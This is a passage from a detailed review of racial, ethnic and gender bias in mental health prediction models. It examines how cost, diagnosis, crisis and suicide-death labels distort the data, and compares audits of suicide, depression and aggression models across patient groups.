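In mental health care, a cost label may have a different bias. In *Predicting high-cost care in a mental health setting*, Colling, Khondoker and colleagues (2020) built a model to predict which new patients of the South London and Maudsley trust would be among the most expensive tenth, costing £2,832 or more in a year. The year began 90 days after a patient's first contact, and the model used data from those 90 days. Its AUC was 0.85 on the following year's patients. The strongest predictors were days in hospital and contacts with community staff, and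 Colling and colleagues recognise that predicting cost from earlier service use is partly circular. Someone who starts a course of therapy in the first 90 days, for example, will probably still be having it afterwards.

In South London, high-cost patients were more likely than others to be Black, so a cost label would not necessarily push Black patients down the list as it did in the American study. But the comparison did not adjust for illness, and the team calculated cost from bed days and outpatient contacts, so a long stay under detention counted as much as one the patient had asked for. The higher cost is therefore not evidence that Black patients had greater need or that the trust served them better. Patients referred by the criminal justice system tended to cost less. Colling and colleagues suggest that much of these patients' contact was with the legal system rather than the trust,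 in which case low cost is a poor measure of how ill they were.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Whether a patient has a recorded diagnosis depends on access to care and recognition by a clinician as well as on illness. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, show how far diagnosis can differ from need. They linked a survey of new mothers in Michigan to claims from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They analysed data from 1,216 women who gave birth between 2016 and 2020 and reported depression during pregnancy or depressive symptoms afterwards. In results weighted to represent the state, 44.5% of the White women and 27.2% of the Black women had a recorded mood or anxiety disorder between a year before the birth and a year after it.

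The Michigan data are close to a real case of the two-group example. A model that perfectly reproduced the diagnoses in the Michigan claims would find 44.5% of the White mothers who reported symptoms and 27.2% of the Black mothers who did, yet its sensitivity measured against those claims would be 100% for both groups.

The gap did not narrow over the five years, even though national bodies had recommended in 2015 and 2016 that all mothers be screened. In the same group's earlier study, of births from 2012 to 2015, 23.8% of White mothers with symptoms and 8.9% of Black mothers with symptoms were diagnosed, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Only 20% of Patients With Postpartum Depression, Anxiety Symptoms Receive Diagnosis* (2023). Those figures are lower than the later study's at least partly because the earlier study counted only postpartum diagnoses, so the difference doesn't show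 that diagnosis improved.

Hall and colleagues cite a conflicting survey in seven American jurisdictions, which found no racial difference in how often women reported having received a diagnosis. They suggest that some women may have reported their own opinion instead of a doctor's. The researchers' own definition of a diagnosis may also have widened the gap, since it required one inpatient claim or two outpatient claims. It would miss a woman who received a diagnosis at one outpatient appointment and never returned, or one who paid for therapy outside Medicaid.

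Labels based on treatment also miss patients who don't want the treatment on offer. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* (Rockett, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of adults in Tennessee's Medicaid programme whose deaths were suicides or possible suicides. In the year before they died, 29% of the Black adults had used prescribed antidepressants, compared with 51% of the White adults. Some of the others may have had talking therapy, but a model that learned need from these prescriptions would have counted most of the Black adults as having no need shortly before they died.

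### Crisis contact and admission

Crises and admissions are closer to what services want to prevent, but someone has to call for help and a clinician has to decide what to do. The label therefore depends on their choices as well as on the patient's health.

Colling and colleagues also tried to predict long stays and readmissions among patients with psychotic or bipolar disorders. The AUC on the following year's patients was 0.63 for a long stay and 0.59 for readmission within 90 days. The strongest predictor of a long stay was detention for treatment under Section 3 of the Mental Health Act, which is a legal decision. Colling and colleagues think the models did poorly partly because the outcomes depended on housing and on support after discharge, which the records did not capture. If a patient is well enough to leave but has nowhere to live, the extra weeks in hospital count towards a long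 stay just as weeks of illness would.

A label can overstate need as well as understate it. If neighbours call the police about one man's behaviour, while another man's family looks after him at home, the data may record a crisis only for the first man. If the police or clinicians intervene more readily with one group, a model could rank that group too high, and adding missing cases to the records would not correct this.

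When staff prevent a crisis, the patient is recorded as not having had one, which can also distort the label. This may have happened in the evaluation of MaST. A model retrained on such data may learn that these patients need less attention, even though that attention kept them well.

### Suicide deaths

Even when a death is recorded, an official has to decide whether it was suicide. A suicide ruling usually requires strong evidence, such as a note, a psychiatric history or reliable witnesses. Without it, the official may record an injury of undetermined intent.

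Rockett and colleagues analysed 105,946 deaths of White, Black and Hispanic people aged 15 and over in the United States from 2003 to 2005 that officials had classified as either suicide or undetermined. Officials ruled 24.5% of the deaths of Black people undetermined, compared with 12.7% for Hispanic people and 12.0% for White people. After adjustment for age, sex, education, method of injury and any mention of a psychiatric disorder on the death certificate, the odds of an undetermined ruling were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people (95% confidence interval 2.22 to 2.57), and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people as for White people.

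Differences in evidence probably explain some of this. In separate data from fewer than 20 states, 31% of White people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black people and 21% of Hispanic people. The adjusted odds of an undetermined ruling were about three times as high when the death certificate mentioned no psychiatric disorder.

If a patient's mental illness goes unrecorded, their death can be recorded wrongly too. Suppose a doctor never diagnoses a man's depression, and a suicide model gives him a low score because his record contains no diagnosis. If he then kills himself, the official investigating his death finds no psychiatric history and may rule the death undetermined. In that case, the developers will count his low score as correct.

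Nobody knows how many of the undetermined deaths were suicides, or whether the share was the same in each group. Rockett and colleagues suggest that poor data might explain much of the gap between Black and White suicide rates, but undetermined deaths alone cannot. The official rates were 5.3 per 100,000 for Black people and 13.5 for White people. Counting every undetermined death as suicide would raise them to only about 7.0 and 15.3. Misclassification could explain most of the gap only if many more suicides were recorded in other categories, such as accidental poisoning, which Rockett and colleagues consider possible. The deaths occurred more than 20 years ago, and practice may have changed since.

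Developers can at least test how much undetermined deaths matter by training and evaluating a suicide model twice, once with those deaths counted as suicides and once without. The Tennessee researchers made a similar comparison in their antidepressant study and got much the same results both ways. A more thorough remedy is the psychological autopsy, in which investigators reconstruct the person's state of mind before death. Rockett and colleagues recommend using it routinely in unclear cases.

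### Two labels for postpartum depression

Models of postpartum depression offer the clearest comparison of labels within mental health. In *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, Park, Hu and colleagues (2021) used Medicaid data on 573,634 women who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. They trained models to predict two recorded outcomes, a diagnosis of postpartum depression and any use of mental health services after the birth. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review, reports their fairness results for service use.

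*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used a label that did not depend on a doctor's diagnosis. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, gives every woman a depression questionnaire soon after a live birth. The models learned to predict whether each of 19,430 patients would screen positive, using facts such as age, race, insurance, complications and psychiatric history. In 2022 the hospital switched from the general PHQ-9 to the Edinburgh scale, which is specific to the period around birth, so the team analysed results from the two questionnaires separately.

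Before any correction for bias, the results were as follows:

| | Recorded diagnosis (Park and colleagues) | Recorded service use (Park and colleagues) | Positive questionnaire (Wong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Black and White | Black and White | All minority groups together and non-Hispanic White |
| Who has the label more often | White women (odds ratio 2.06) | White women (odds ratio 1.37) | Minority women (odds ratio 1.47 on the PHQ-9, 1.38 on the Edinburgh scale) |
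| Whom the model flags more often | White women; it flags Black women 0.31 times as often | White women; it flags Black women 0.45 times as often | Minority women, by 24 percentage points |
| Whom the model misses more often | Black women, by 19 percentage points | Black women, by 11 percentage points | White women, by 18 percentage points |

The disparity reversed direction when the label changed, but the two studies also differ in other ways. One covers women on low incomes across the country and the other a single hospital where most patients were White, and Wong and colleagues combined several minority groups. A better test would be to train one model on diagnoses and another on questionnaires in the same women, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. Still, Hall and colleagues found in a single population that White mothers with symptoms were much more likely to have a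 diagnosis, so the label probably explains much of the reversal.

Questionnaire results were much harder to predict. The AUCs in Los Angeles ranged from 0.602 to 0.635, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 0.94 or more for recorded postpartum depression. The populations and inputs differ, but part of the gap is consistent with diagnoses being easier to predict than symptoms. Women who already have a psychiatric diagnosis or prescription are in contact with doctors who know their history and may look for a relapse. A developer who chose a label by its AUC would tend to choose the one that depends more on past care.

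The questionnaire did not make the model fair by every standard either. The model missed 18 percentage points more of the White women who screened positive, which is a serious failure of equal opportunity. When Wong and colleagues gave some patients more weight in training to even out the groups, the difference shrank to about 2 points. They were wary of this correction because it gave extra weight to White women, who already have better access to diagnosis and treatment. Their concern is reasonable for care as a whole, but the White women the model misses also need help.

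An earlier study in Chicago, which Wong and colleagues discuss, also used questionnaire scores but reached the opposite conclusion about fairness. Its model had a lower AUC for Black and Latina women, even though they made up most of the data. Both results could be right, because a model can miss fewer women in a group while wrongly flagging more of them, which can lower the AUC.

### Do questionnaires measure the same thing in every group?

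A questionnaire is a fair label only if equally depressed people tend to get the same score whatever group they belong to, and some evidence suggests they do not. Wong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which low-income Black women in American cities reported milder symptoms on questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses. The usual cut-offs therefore missed more of them, and the studies recommended lower ones.

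If this holds in Michigan, the survey there missed some depressed Black mothers. Women who don't disclose symptoms on a survey are probably less likely to disclose them to a doctor, so the true gap in diagnosis may be wider than Hall and colleagues found.

The setting of a depression screening can matter as much as the questions. At Cedars-Sinai, a woman might have to answer questions about suicidal thoughts with relatives in the room, or just after an emergency caesarean. The questionnaire, the PHQ-9, may also pick up things other than depression, because it asks about tiredness and poor sleep, which most people have a few days after a birth. The hospital deliberately set a low cut-off of 5 out of 27 for a positive result, so its label probably includes many women who were exhausted or mildly distressed.

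Different cut-offs define different outcomes. Cedars-Sinai used 8 on the Edinburgh scale, while a Chinese model described in *Development and external validation of an explainable XGBoost model* (2026) used 9. That paper describes its model as predicting symptoms as defined by the questionnaire, because nobody confirmed them in a clinical interview. In Bradford, the size of the gap between White British and minority women also depended on the cut-off.

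Wong and colleagues argue that a biased questionnaire is easier to correct than a biased diagnosis, because a service can lower the cut-off for a group whose members under-report. This works only if someone has interviewed enough people in that group to know where the cut-off should be, and if everyone fills in the questionnaire. In the Midwestern health system where Spanish-speaking women received fewer screenings, many of their labels would be missing.

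### Estimating the unrecorded cases

Another approach, positive-unlabelled learning, keeps the recorded diagnosis as the label and estimates how many cases it misses. It treats patients with a code as confirmed cases and everyone else as a mixture of healthy people and undiagnosed cases, whereas ordinary training treats every patient without a code as healthy. In the two-group example, an uncoded patient would count on average as 4.8% of a case in group A (40 of 840) and 11.1% of a case in group B (100 of 900).

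The simplest version assumes that nobody has a code by mistake and that every person in need has the same chance of getting one. Then

chance of being in need = predicted chance of having a code ÷ share of cases that have a code.

Only half of group B's cases have a code, so a patient in that group with a 10% predicted chance of having one would have a 20% chance of being in need. In group A, where 80% of cases have a code, the same prediction would imply a 12.5% chance.

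It is hard to find out what share of patients in need have that need recorded. In group B, 10% of patients have a code. Perhaps 20% are in need and clinicians record half of them, or 12.5% are in need and clinicians record 80%. Both would produce the same rate of codes, so choosing between them requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

Researchers commonly estimate the share of ill patients who have the code from those whose records make it practically certain that they are ill. If 70 out of 100 of these patients have the code, researchers assume that 70% of all ill patients do. But these patients are likely to be the best documented. In South London, for example, general hospitals were much more likely to have coded a psychiatric illness in patients they admitted often. Applying their share to everyone would make the correction far too small for people with the sparsest records.

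The Michigan data also contradict the assumption that every case is equally likely to be recorded. Among mothers with symptoms, the odds of a diagnosis were 1.8 times as high for those with more physical health problems and 1.6 times as high for those with three or more major life stresses. More elaborate methods let the chance of recording vary with such factors, but they require researchers to separate a factor's effect on recording from its effect on illness. Patients with many past appointments, for example, could be more likely to have a diagnosis both because they are more likely to be ill and because their illness is more likely to be recorded.

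A method that looks only for missing cases assumes that every recorded case is real, which is doubtful for some diagnoses. If psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia too readily in Black men, as some researchers suspect, the method will accept the false cases and may add more like them.

Dividing every patient's score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a service that selects the top 25 patients would still select the same 25. The correction changes the ranking only if the share of people with symptoms who are diagnosed differs between patients. With Michigan's figures, a 10% predicted chance of a diagnosis would become a 22% chance of having symptoms for a White mother and 37% for a Black mother. This correction assumes that the survey is equally accurate for both groups, and it requires the service to use race in the calculation. The order within each group would still be the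 same.

Liu and colleagues tried a related correction. They suspected that their hospital's recorded rate of postpartum depression reflected treatment instead of illness, so they recalculated the training patients' weights using a published rate of one in seven. In the 2019 data, the model still flagged non-White patients only half as often as White patients, and its sensitivity fell from 95% to 71%. This kind of weighting makes the recorded cases count for more but adds no examples of women whose depression went undiagnosed, so it works well only if those women resemble the ones with a diagnosis.

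The most reliable way to estimate the share of people in need who have a diagnosis code is to interview a random sample of patients, including people with low scores and no diagnosis. If a service interviewed 500 people in group B, it would find about 100 in need. If half of them had a code, the estimate would be 50%, give or take about 10 percentage points. A patient with a 10% predicted chance of having a code would then have between a 17% and 25% chance of being in need.

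## Which groups do tested models miss, and which do they wrongly flag?

In April 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and care provider, published what was probably the first test of modern models that predict suicide risk in separate racial and ethnic groups. Other teams have since tested models of suicide attempts, childhood mental health problems and aggression. All of them counted errors by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, so their results leave out anyone whose suicide attempt or illness nobody recorded.

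### Suicide deaths after outpatient visits

Coley and colleagues collected records of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1,433,543 patients in seven American health systems between 2009 and 2017. They trained two models on half of the patients to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit, and tested the models on the other half. One model was a random forest, and the other used logistic regression, a traditional method that adds up weighted risk factors. The inputs included age, sex, race, insurance, diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts, past mental health care and answers to the PHQ-9 questionnaire.

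Suppose staff had followed up the 10% of visits with the highest scores from the logistic regression model. They would have caught 62.2% of the White patients' visits that preceded a suicide (95% confidence interval 59.2 to 65.0). The figure was 27.5% for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity (21.0 to 34.7) and 10.0% for Black patients (0 to 23.0). With the random forest, the three figures were 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%. Coley had expected the random forest to be more accurate across groups, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), which also gives the AUCs:

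| Race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

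The sensitivity for Black patients is based on very few cases. The 65 visits are from the whole dataset, and only about half would have been in the test data. Flagging three and two visits out of 30 would give the sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7%. One person can also account for several visits. The dataset had 768 suicides after 3,143 visits, or about four visits per death, so 30 visits may represent only seven or eight people. Even so, the gap is hard to dismiss as chance, because the top of the confidence interval for Black patients is far below the bottom of the interval for White patients.

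The evidence is much stronger for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity. They had the highest suicide rate of any group, more than twice that of White patients, and the models missed over 70% of their visits that preceded a suicide. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked whether these patients distrusted the health system or had too few appointments for staff to record the information. Part of their high suicide rate could be an artefact of record-keeping, since patients who die soon after joining a health system have had few visits at which staff could ask about their race or ethnicity.

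The logistic regression model's AUC was not far below its AUC for White patients when it scored Black patients, so it could rank Black patients by risk in roughly the right order. But few of the Black patients who later died by suicide reached the threshold used for all groups. The recorded suicide rate after White patients' visits was nearly five times the rate after Black patients' visits, and a model that uses race as an input can learn from this difference to give Black patients lower scores. This cannot fully explain the missed cases, because Hispanic patients also had a low recorded rate and the models' sensitivity for them was high.

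Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) gives the researchers' explanations for the inequity. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health care, so their records contain less information about risk. Clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat them when they do get care. Officials may also have misclassified some of their suicides as accidents. Coley added that current methods maximise accuracy across the whole population, which favours the largest group.

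These are reasonable suggestions, but the study did not test any of them. Barriers to diagnosis would also affect Hispanic patients if they resemble the Hispanic women in Indiana, who were much less likely than White women to have a recorded diagnosis. Yet the logistic regression model had its highest AUC for Hispanic patients. Gregory Simon, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that the samples may have been too small, and that "we cannot say exactly which reason is responsible."

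A more complex model is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) compared logistic regression with random forests, neural networks and combinations of them, using data on 25.8 million visits in seven health systems. The best combination used about 1,500 predictors and raised the AUC by only 0.006 to 0.020 over a logistic regression with 100. Results were similar in subgroups defined by race, ethnicity and sex.

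### Models of suicide attempts

By 2021, several Kaiser regions and the Veterans Health Administration were using suicide models in care, but none used either of the two that Coley and colleagues had tested. Kaiser's models predicted suicide attempts or self-harm instead of deaths. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute announced that an audit of the model used in Washington State had found no racial or ethnic disparities in its performance. The announcement gives no figures, so readers can't tell how many cases the auditors had in each group or how large a gap they could have detected.

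An audit of attempts has far more cases to work with than an audit of deaths. In Shortreed and colleagues' test data, a suicide attempt followed 0.52% of Black patients' visits to mental health specialists within 90 days, while a suicide death followed about 0.002%. Of the roughly 400,000 such visits, about 2,000 preceded an attempt and probably fewer than ten preceded a death. The rates for Black and White patients were also much closer for attempts (0.52% and 0.71%) than for the deaths in Coley's data, so a model that predicts attempts is less likely to rank Black patients low. Black people's deaths were more often ruled undetermined, which may account for some of the difference in suicide death rates.

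The results of a later test at Kaiser Permanente Northern California were less reassuring than its headline. In *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023) applied an existing logistic regression model to 1,408,682 outpatient mental health visits by 254,777 patients aged 12 or older. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports that the AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between groups.

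But at a false positive rate of 5%, sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (95% confidence interval 22 to 36) to 48% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (35 to 60). The model therefore missed nearly three quarters of the visits that preceded an attempt among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who also had the highest rate of attempts, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall.

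At a false positive rate of 1%, sensitivity was lowest (7%) for patients whose race was "other" or unreported, and highest (38%) again for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. AUC averages over every threshold, but a service with few staff uses only the very top of the ranking, where these gaps appear. If the auditors in Washington State relied mainly on AUC, they could have missed gaps of this size.

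A model can have a high AUC for a group and still underestimate that group's risk. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* describes a depression model that had an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.74 for White patients, yet underestimated Black patients' risk. The model also underestimated women's risk and overestimated men's, although its AUCs for women and men were almost identical.

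Researchers at Vanderbilt University tested their suicide model on new patients as they arrived. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* reports that its performance held up across demographic groups. Among the patients with the highest scores, staff would need to assess 373 White patients or 176 Black patients to find one who later attempted suicide. Flags for Black patients were therefore right about twice as often as flags for White patients.

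This could mean that Black patients had to be at greater risk than White patients before the model would flag them, so it does not show that the model found more of the Black patients who were at risk. The numbers are also not very precise. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* that only 85 of the 77,973 patients had a suicide attempt in the analysis.

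The best evidence that models perform similarly for Black and White patients comes from adolescents. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* describes a model with an AUC of 0.79 for Black adolescents and 0.82 for White adolescents, a difference that chance could easily explain. The data included 200 Black adolescents who had attempted suicide, so a large difference in AUC would probably have shown up. But AUC is a poor guide to how many of those 200 the model would miss at a particular threshold, as the Northern California results showed.

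### American Indian patients

Coley's models had their lowest AUCs for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but the dataset included only 21 visits by these patients that preceded a suicide. With the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe, Haroz and colleagues tested existing models on records from a Southwestern unit of the Indian Health Service, the federal health system for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The records covered 331,588 visits by 13,761 adults, 94% of whom were American Indian or Alaska Native.

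One model was Vanderbilt's, a random forest with 713 features. The other came from the Mental Health Research Network, the group of health systems that also supported Coley's study. It uses logistic regression and was built for primary care. Haroz and colleagues compared both with the unit's existing screening, defined as a recent positive questionnaire, a recent diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or any earlier recorded suicide attempt. They expected both models to perform worse than in their original populations.

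| | AUC for a suicide attempt within 90 days | AUC for a suicide death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Research network's model | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.92) |
| Vanderbilt's model | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.63 (0.46 to 0.80) |
| Existing screening | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.70) | 0.48 |

The network's model did much better than expected, even though most of its original patients had private insurance, compared with 11% at the Southwestern unit, and only about 1% of the original visits were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. So a model can work well for people who were a small minority in its training data.

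Differences in who was included may explain why this seems to contradict Coley's AUC of 0.599. Coley's patients were all seeing mental health specialists, whereas Haroz and colleagues included nearly everyone who came to the clinic or emergency department. Ranking people is easier when many of them have no mental health problem. Both studies provide only weak evidence about deaths. In the Southwest, only 18 of the people who died by suicide had a relevant visit in the 90 days before their death.

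The model was not clearly more efficient than screening either. Existing screening caught about 35% of the visits that preceded an attempt, and staff had to evaluate 39 visits for each one caught. At the same sensitivity, the network's model required 50 evaluations, with a confidence interval of 28 to 74. Its advantage was that a service could lower the threshold to find more people, but catching 70% of the visits that preceded an attempt would mean evaluating 123 visits for each one caught.

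In a 2026 follow-up study, *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues analysed 26,896 emergency department visits by 7,897 adults at an Indian Health Service facility. They used a model that their group had trained on the facility's own records. At each visit, staff had also asked a few screening questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A suicide attempt or death followed 102 of the visits within 90 days.

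| Whom staff would follow up | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who screened positive | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| The top 5% of scores | 42.9% | 3.5% |
| The top 25% of scores | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| The top 25%, plus anyone who screened positive | 79.5% | 1.2% |
| Only those in the top 5% who also screened positive | 12.9% | 5.0% |

Of the 55 patients who attempted suicide or died, 41 had not screened positive at any emergency visit in the previous 90 days, including everyone who died. The model found many more of the 55, but following up on the top quarter of scores would have meant about nine patients a day, with roughly one flag in 80 preceding an attempt or death. The sensitivity estimates are also uncertain because so few patients attempted suicide or died. For the top 5% of scores, the confidence interval ran from 28.7% to 57.2%.

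Goklish and colleagues point out that the model's inputs included earlier screening results, so the comparison shows how much the rest of the record adds to screening. Their main analysis excluded the 37% of emergency visits with no recorded screening. Data on suicide deaths came from the Tribe's own surveillance system, so missed suicides are probably less of a problem than in most health records.

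Almost 98% of the patients were American Indian, so the study cannot show whether the model works equally well for other groups. But for a service that mainly treats American Indian patients, a test like this is more useful than a comparison in which they are a tiny minority.

### Groups with almost no recorded cases

The research network's model performed worse in Massachusetts than in the Southwest. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied it to 755,322 visits at UMass Memorial Health, about 84% of them by White patients. The AUC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in specialist mental health care, compared with 0.81 in the Southwest. A model can therefore transfer poorly even when most patients are White. Part of the reason for the lower AUC may be that everyone in the Massachusetts study had a mental health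 diagnosis, which makes patients harder to tell apart by risk.

When the team trained new models on the Massachusetts data, the AUCs rose to as much as 0.80 in primary care and 0.98 in specialist care. These figures are probably too high because the researchers divided the data by visit instead of by patient. One person's visits could appear in both the training and the test data, so a model could do well partly by recognising patients from the training data. Coley and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a patient's visits in the same half.

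Josselyn and colleagues then chose a high-sensitivity model for each setting and compared its results across groups. Some of these models missed every Black patient who attempted suicide. But the primary care test data contained only one such patient, so sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%. The specialist care data contained 12. If a model found six of them, its true sensitivity for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

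The team also divided one group's sensitivity by the other's and treated a ratio below 0.80 as unfair. By race, the ratio was below 0.60 in three of the four combinations of training and test settings. Josselyn and colleagues describe this as unfair treatment of Black patients and say it agrees with earlier research, but with so few cases, the study adds very little to that research. The results for Hispanic patients, who made around 32,000 of the test visits, deserve more attention. The models did worse for them on every measure, especially sensitivity.

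A study of Welsh children had a similar result and the same weakness. Its best model did not identify any of the Black children in the test data who had a recorded mental health problem. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (Crowley, Parkin and colleagues, 2025) linked health, education and social care records for 26,820 children aged 10 to 17 who had received social care. A child had a recorded problem if a doctor had diagnosed one or if the child had received, or was waiting for, specialist mental health care. The best model used gradient boosting, like the Birmingham crisis model, and had an AUC of 0.75.

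Crowley and colleagues warn that the test data included too few children from many ethnic groups to tell real differences from chance. The test set had about 5,400 children, a fifth of the data. Almost 90% of the whole sample was White, so about 560 of the test children would have belonged to all other groups combined or had no recorded ethnicity.

The model's setup also contributed. The team adjusted several of their other models so that missing a child with a problem counted about four times as much as wrongly flagging one without. Their software did not allow this for gradient boosting, so that model flagged few children in any ethnic group. The logistic regression model balanced the two errors better, although it too was worse at finding problems in Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children. Its overall accuracy was only slightly lower, and it could well be the better choice for a service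 that wants to find children who need help.

The Welsh model may also have learned to give lower scores to children whom services rarely saw. A lack of dental checks and immunisations was associated with a lower risk of mental health problems, the reverse of what Crowley and colleagues expected. They suggest this could be noise or a peculiarity of the data. Alternatively, children who miss routine appointments may also be less likely to get a diagnosis, in which case the label would make them look healthier than they are.

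### Gender, and gender with race

Comparisons by race alone can hide differences between men and women. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts*, a preprint, describes tests of models at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The models predicted suicide attempts in the 18 months after a randomly chosen visit. The researchers tested them on 1,210,222 general outpatients, 13,098 psychiatric emergency patients and 7,825 psychiatric inpatients.

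The models consistently performed better for men than for women. The results by race alone were mixed. Among general outpatients, the AUC was higher for White patients than for Hispanic patients, but in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients.

The researchers compared intersectional groups (race and gender together) only among the general outpatients, by far the largest sample. In that sample, the model had higher AUC, sensitivity and positive predictive value for White men than for White women or Hispanic women. Its positive predictive value was also higher for Black men than for Black women, and for Hispanic men than for Hispanic women. An audit that compared all White patients with all Hispanic patients would have combined the model's better results for White men with its worse results for White women, understating the gap between White men and Hispanic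 women.

The researchers conclude that gender probably explains most of these differences and that the evidence of disparities by race alone is limited. The differences in positive predictive value may partly reflect how rare attempts were in each group. The lower sensitivity for White and Hispanic women is better evidence that the model misses them.

In Wales, both models that the team checked for fairness also found a larger share of the boys with recorded problems than of the girls. Boys had such problems slightly more often (21.3% against 18.4%), which Crowley and colleagues think explains only part of the gap. The Cincinnati anxiety models also missed more girls. In the Californian emergency study, however, codes were better at identifying self-harm in girls. Models don't consistently serve one sex worse, so a service has to check its own model.

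### Wrongly flagged on a psychiatric ward

The main danger of a model that predicts aggression is a wrong flag, which can lead to restraint. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* (2026) reports a test of a random forest model at a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto. The researchers trained it on structured data from 17,703 patients who received acute care between January 2016 and May 2022, covering 42,719 days of observation. Its AUC for predicting aggressive incidents was 0.812.

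The model did not meet equalised odds, because both sensitivity and the false positive rate differed between groups. It wrongly flagged Black and Middle Eastern patients more often than others. It also had higher false positive rates for men, patients brought in by police, and people in unstable or supportive housing. Middle Eastern men had the highest false positive rate of any combination of race and gender.

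A model can have a higher false positive rate for one group without overestimating that group's risk. Suppose the police bring in 100 patients, 20 of whom become aggressive, and another 100 come in on their own, 5 of whom become aggressive. A model that used only how patients arrived would give the first group a risk of 20% and the second a risk of 5%, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated. If staff set the threshold at 10%, the model would flag everyone the police brought in, including the 80 who do not become aggressive, and no one who came in on their own.

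Those 80 patients would still face the consequences of a wrong flag, and many may have had little control over how they got to hospital. A person whose family can drive him there is more likely to avoid the police than someone who becomes ill alone in a public place. The researchers also mention racial profiling by police as one way inequities can enter the training data.

Nurses at the hospital had made similar errors without the model. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared staff ratings with actual violent incidents for 7,424 patients over 12,650 stays between 2016 and 2022. According to Psychiatric News (2024), the nurses estimated each patient's risk for the next 24 hours with a checklist that covers impulsivity, irritability, unwillingness to follow directions and negative attitude. Several of these items require judgement, and a frightened patient just brought in by police could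 easily score high on all of them.

Staff ratings of violence risk matched what happened in 76% of cases, mostly ones where staff had rated a patient as low risk and no violence followed. The ratings were much less accurate for Black patients, people brought in by the police and those in supported or unstable housing. Before adjustment, staff wrongly gave high ratings to men more often than to women, and to Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients more often than to White patients.

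When Dharma and colleagues adjusted for all the factors together, the differences by race and gender shrank or were no longer statistically significant. Patients brought in by police were still 2.14 times as likely as those who came in on their own to get a high rating without becoming violent (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). Housing and most psychiatric diagnoses also remained significant. The researchers conclude that police admission, housing and severe mental illness were the main causes of the racial differences in the ratings.

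Black patients could still have been treated unfairly despite the adjusted result. If the police are more likely to bring in a Black person than an equally ill White person, and nurses expect violence from anyone who arrives with the police, Black patients will get more wrong ratings. Adjusting for police admission removes that effect from the comparison by race, but the patients still experience it. The adjustment suggests that training nurses to avoid racial bias may help less than changing how people in crisis reach the hospital and how staff interpret a police escort.

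As with MaST, some apparent false alarms could be correct warnings, because staff may have calmed or medicated the patient before anything happened. If staff step in earlier with some groups than others, false positive rates will not be directly comparable between groups, for either the nurses' ratings or the model.

The two Toronto studies overlap in time and use records from the same hospital, so they do not independently confirm each other. Together they make it doubtful that replacing nurses' ratings with a model would remove the problem, since both the ratings and the models produced more false alarms for patients who had arrived with the police or lacked stable housing. Other developers have not yet tested for this bias. Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) describe a new early warning model for psychiatric inpatients that outperforms existing clinical tools, but they leave its effects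 on equity to future work.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Missing data on race is one of the more consistent warning signs that a model will miss patients. Coley's models missed most of the suicides among patients with no recorded race. At its strictest threshold, the Northern California model had its lowest sensitivity for patients whose race was "other" or unreported. The two groups differ, since the Californian group had the lowest rate of suicide attempts and Coley's had the highest rate of suicide. But in both studies, an audit that dropped patients without a recorded race would have hidden some of the worst results.

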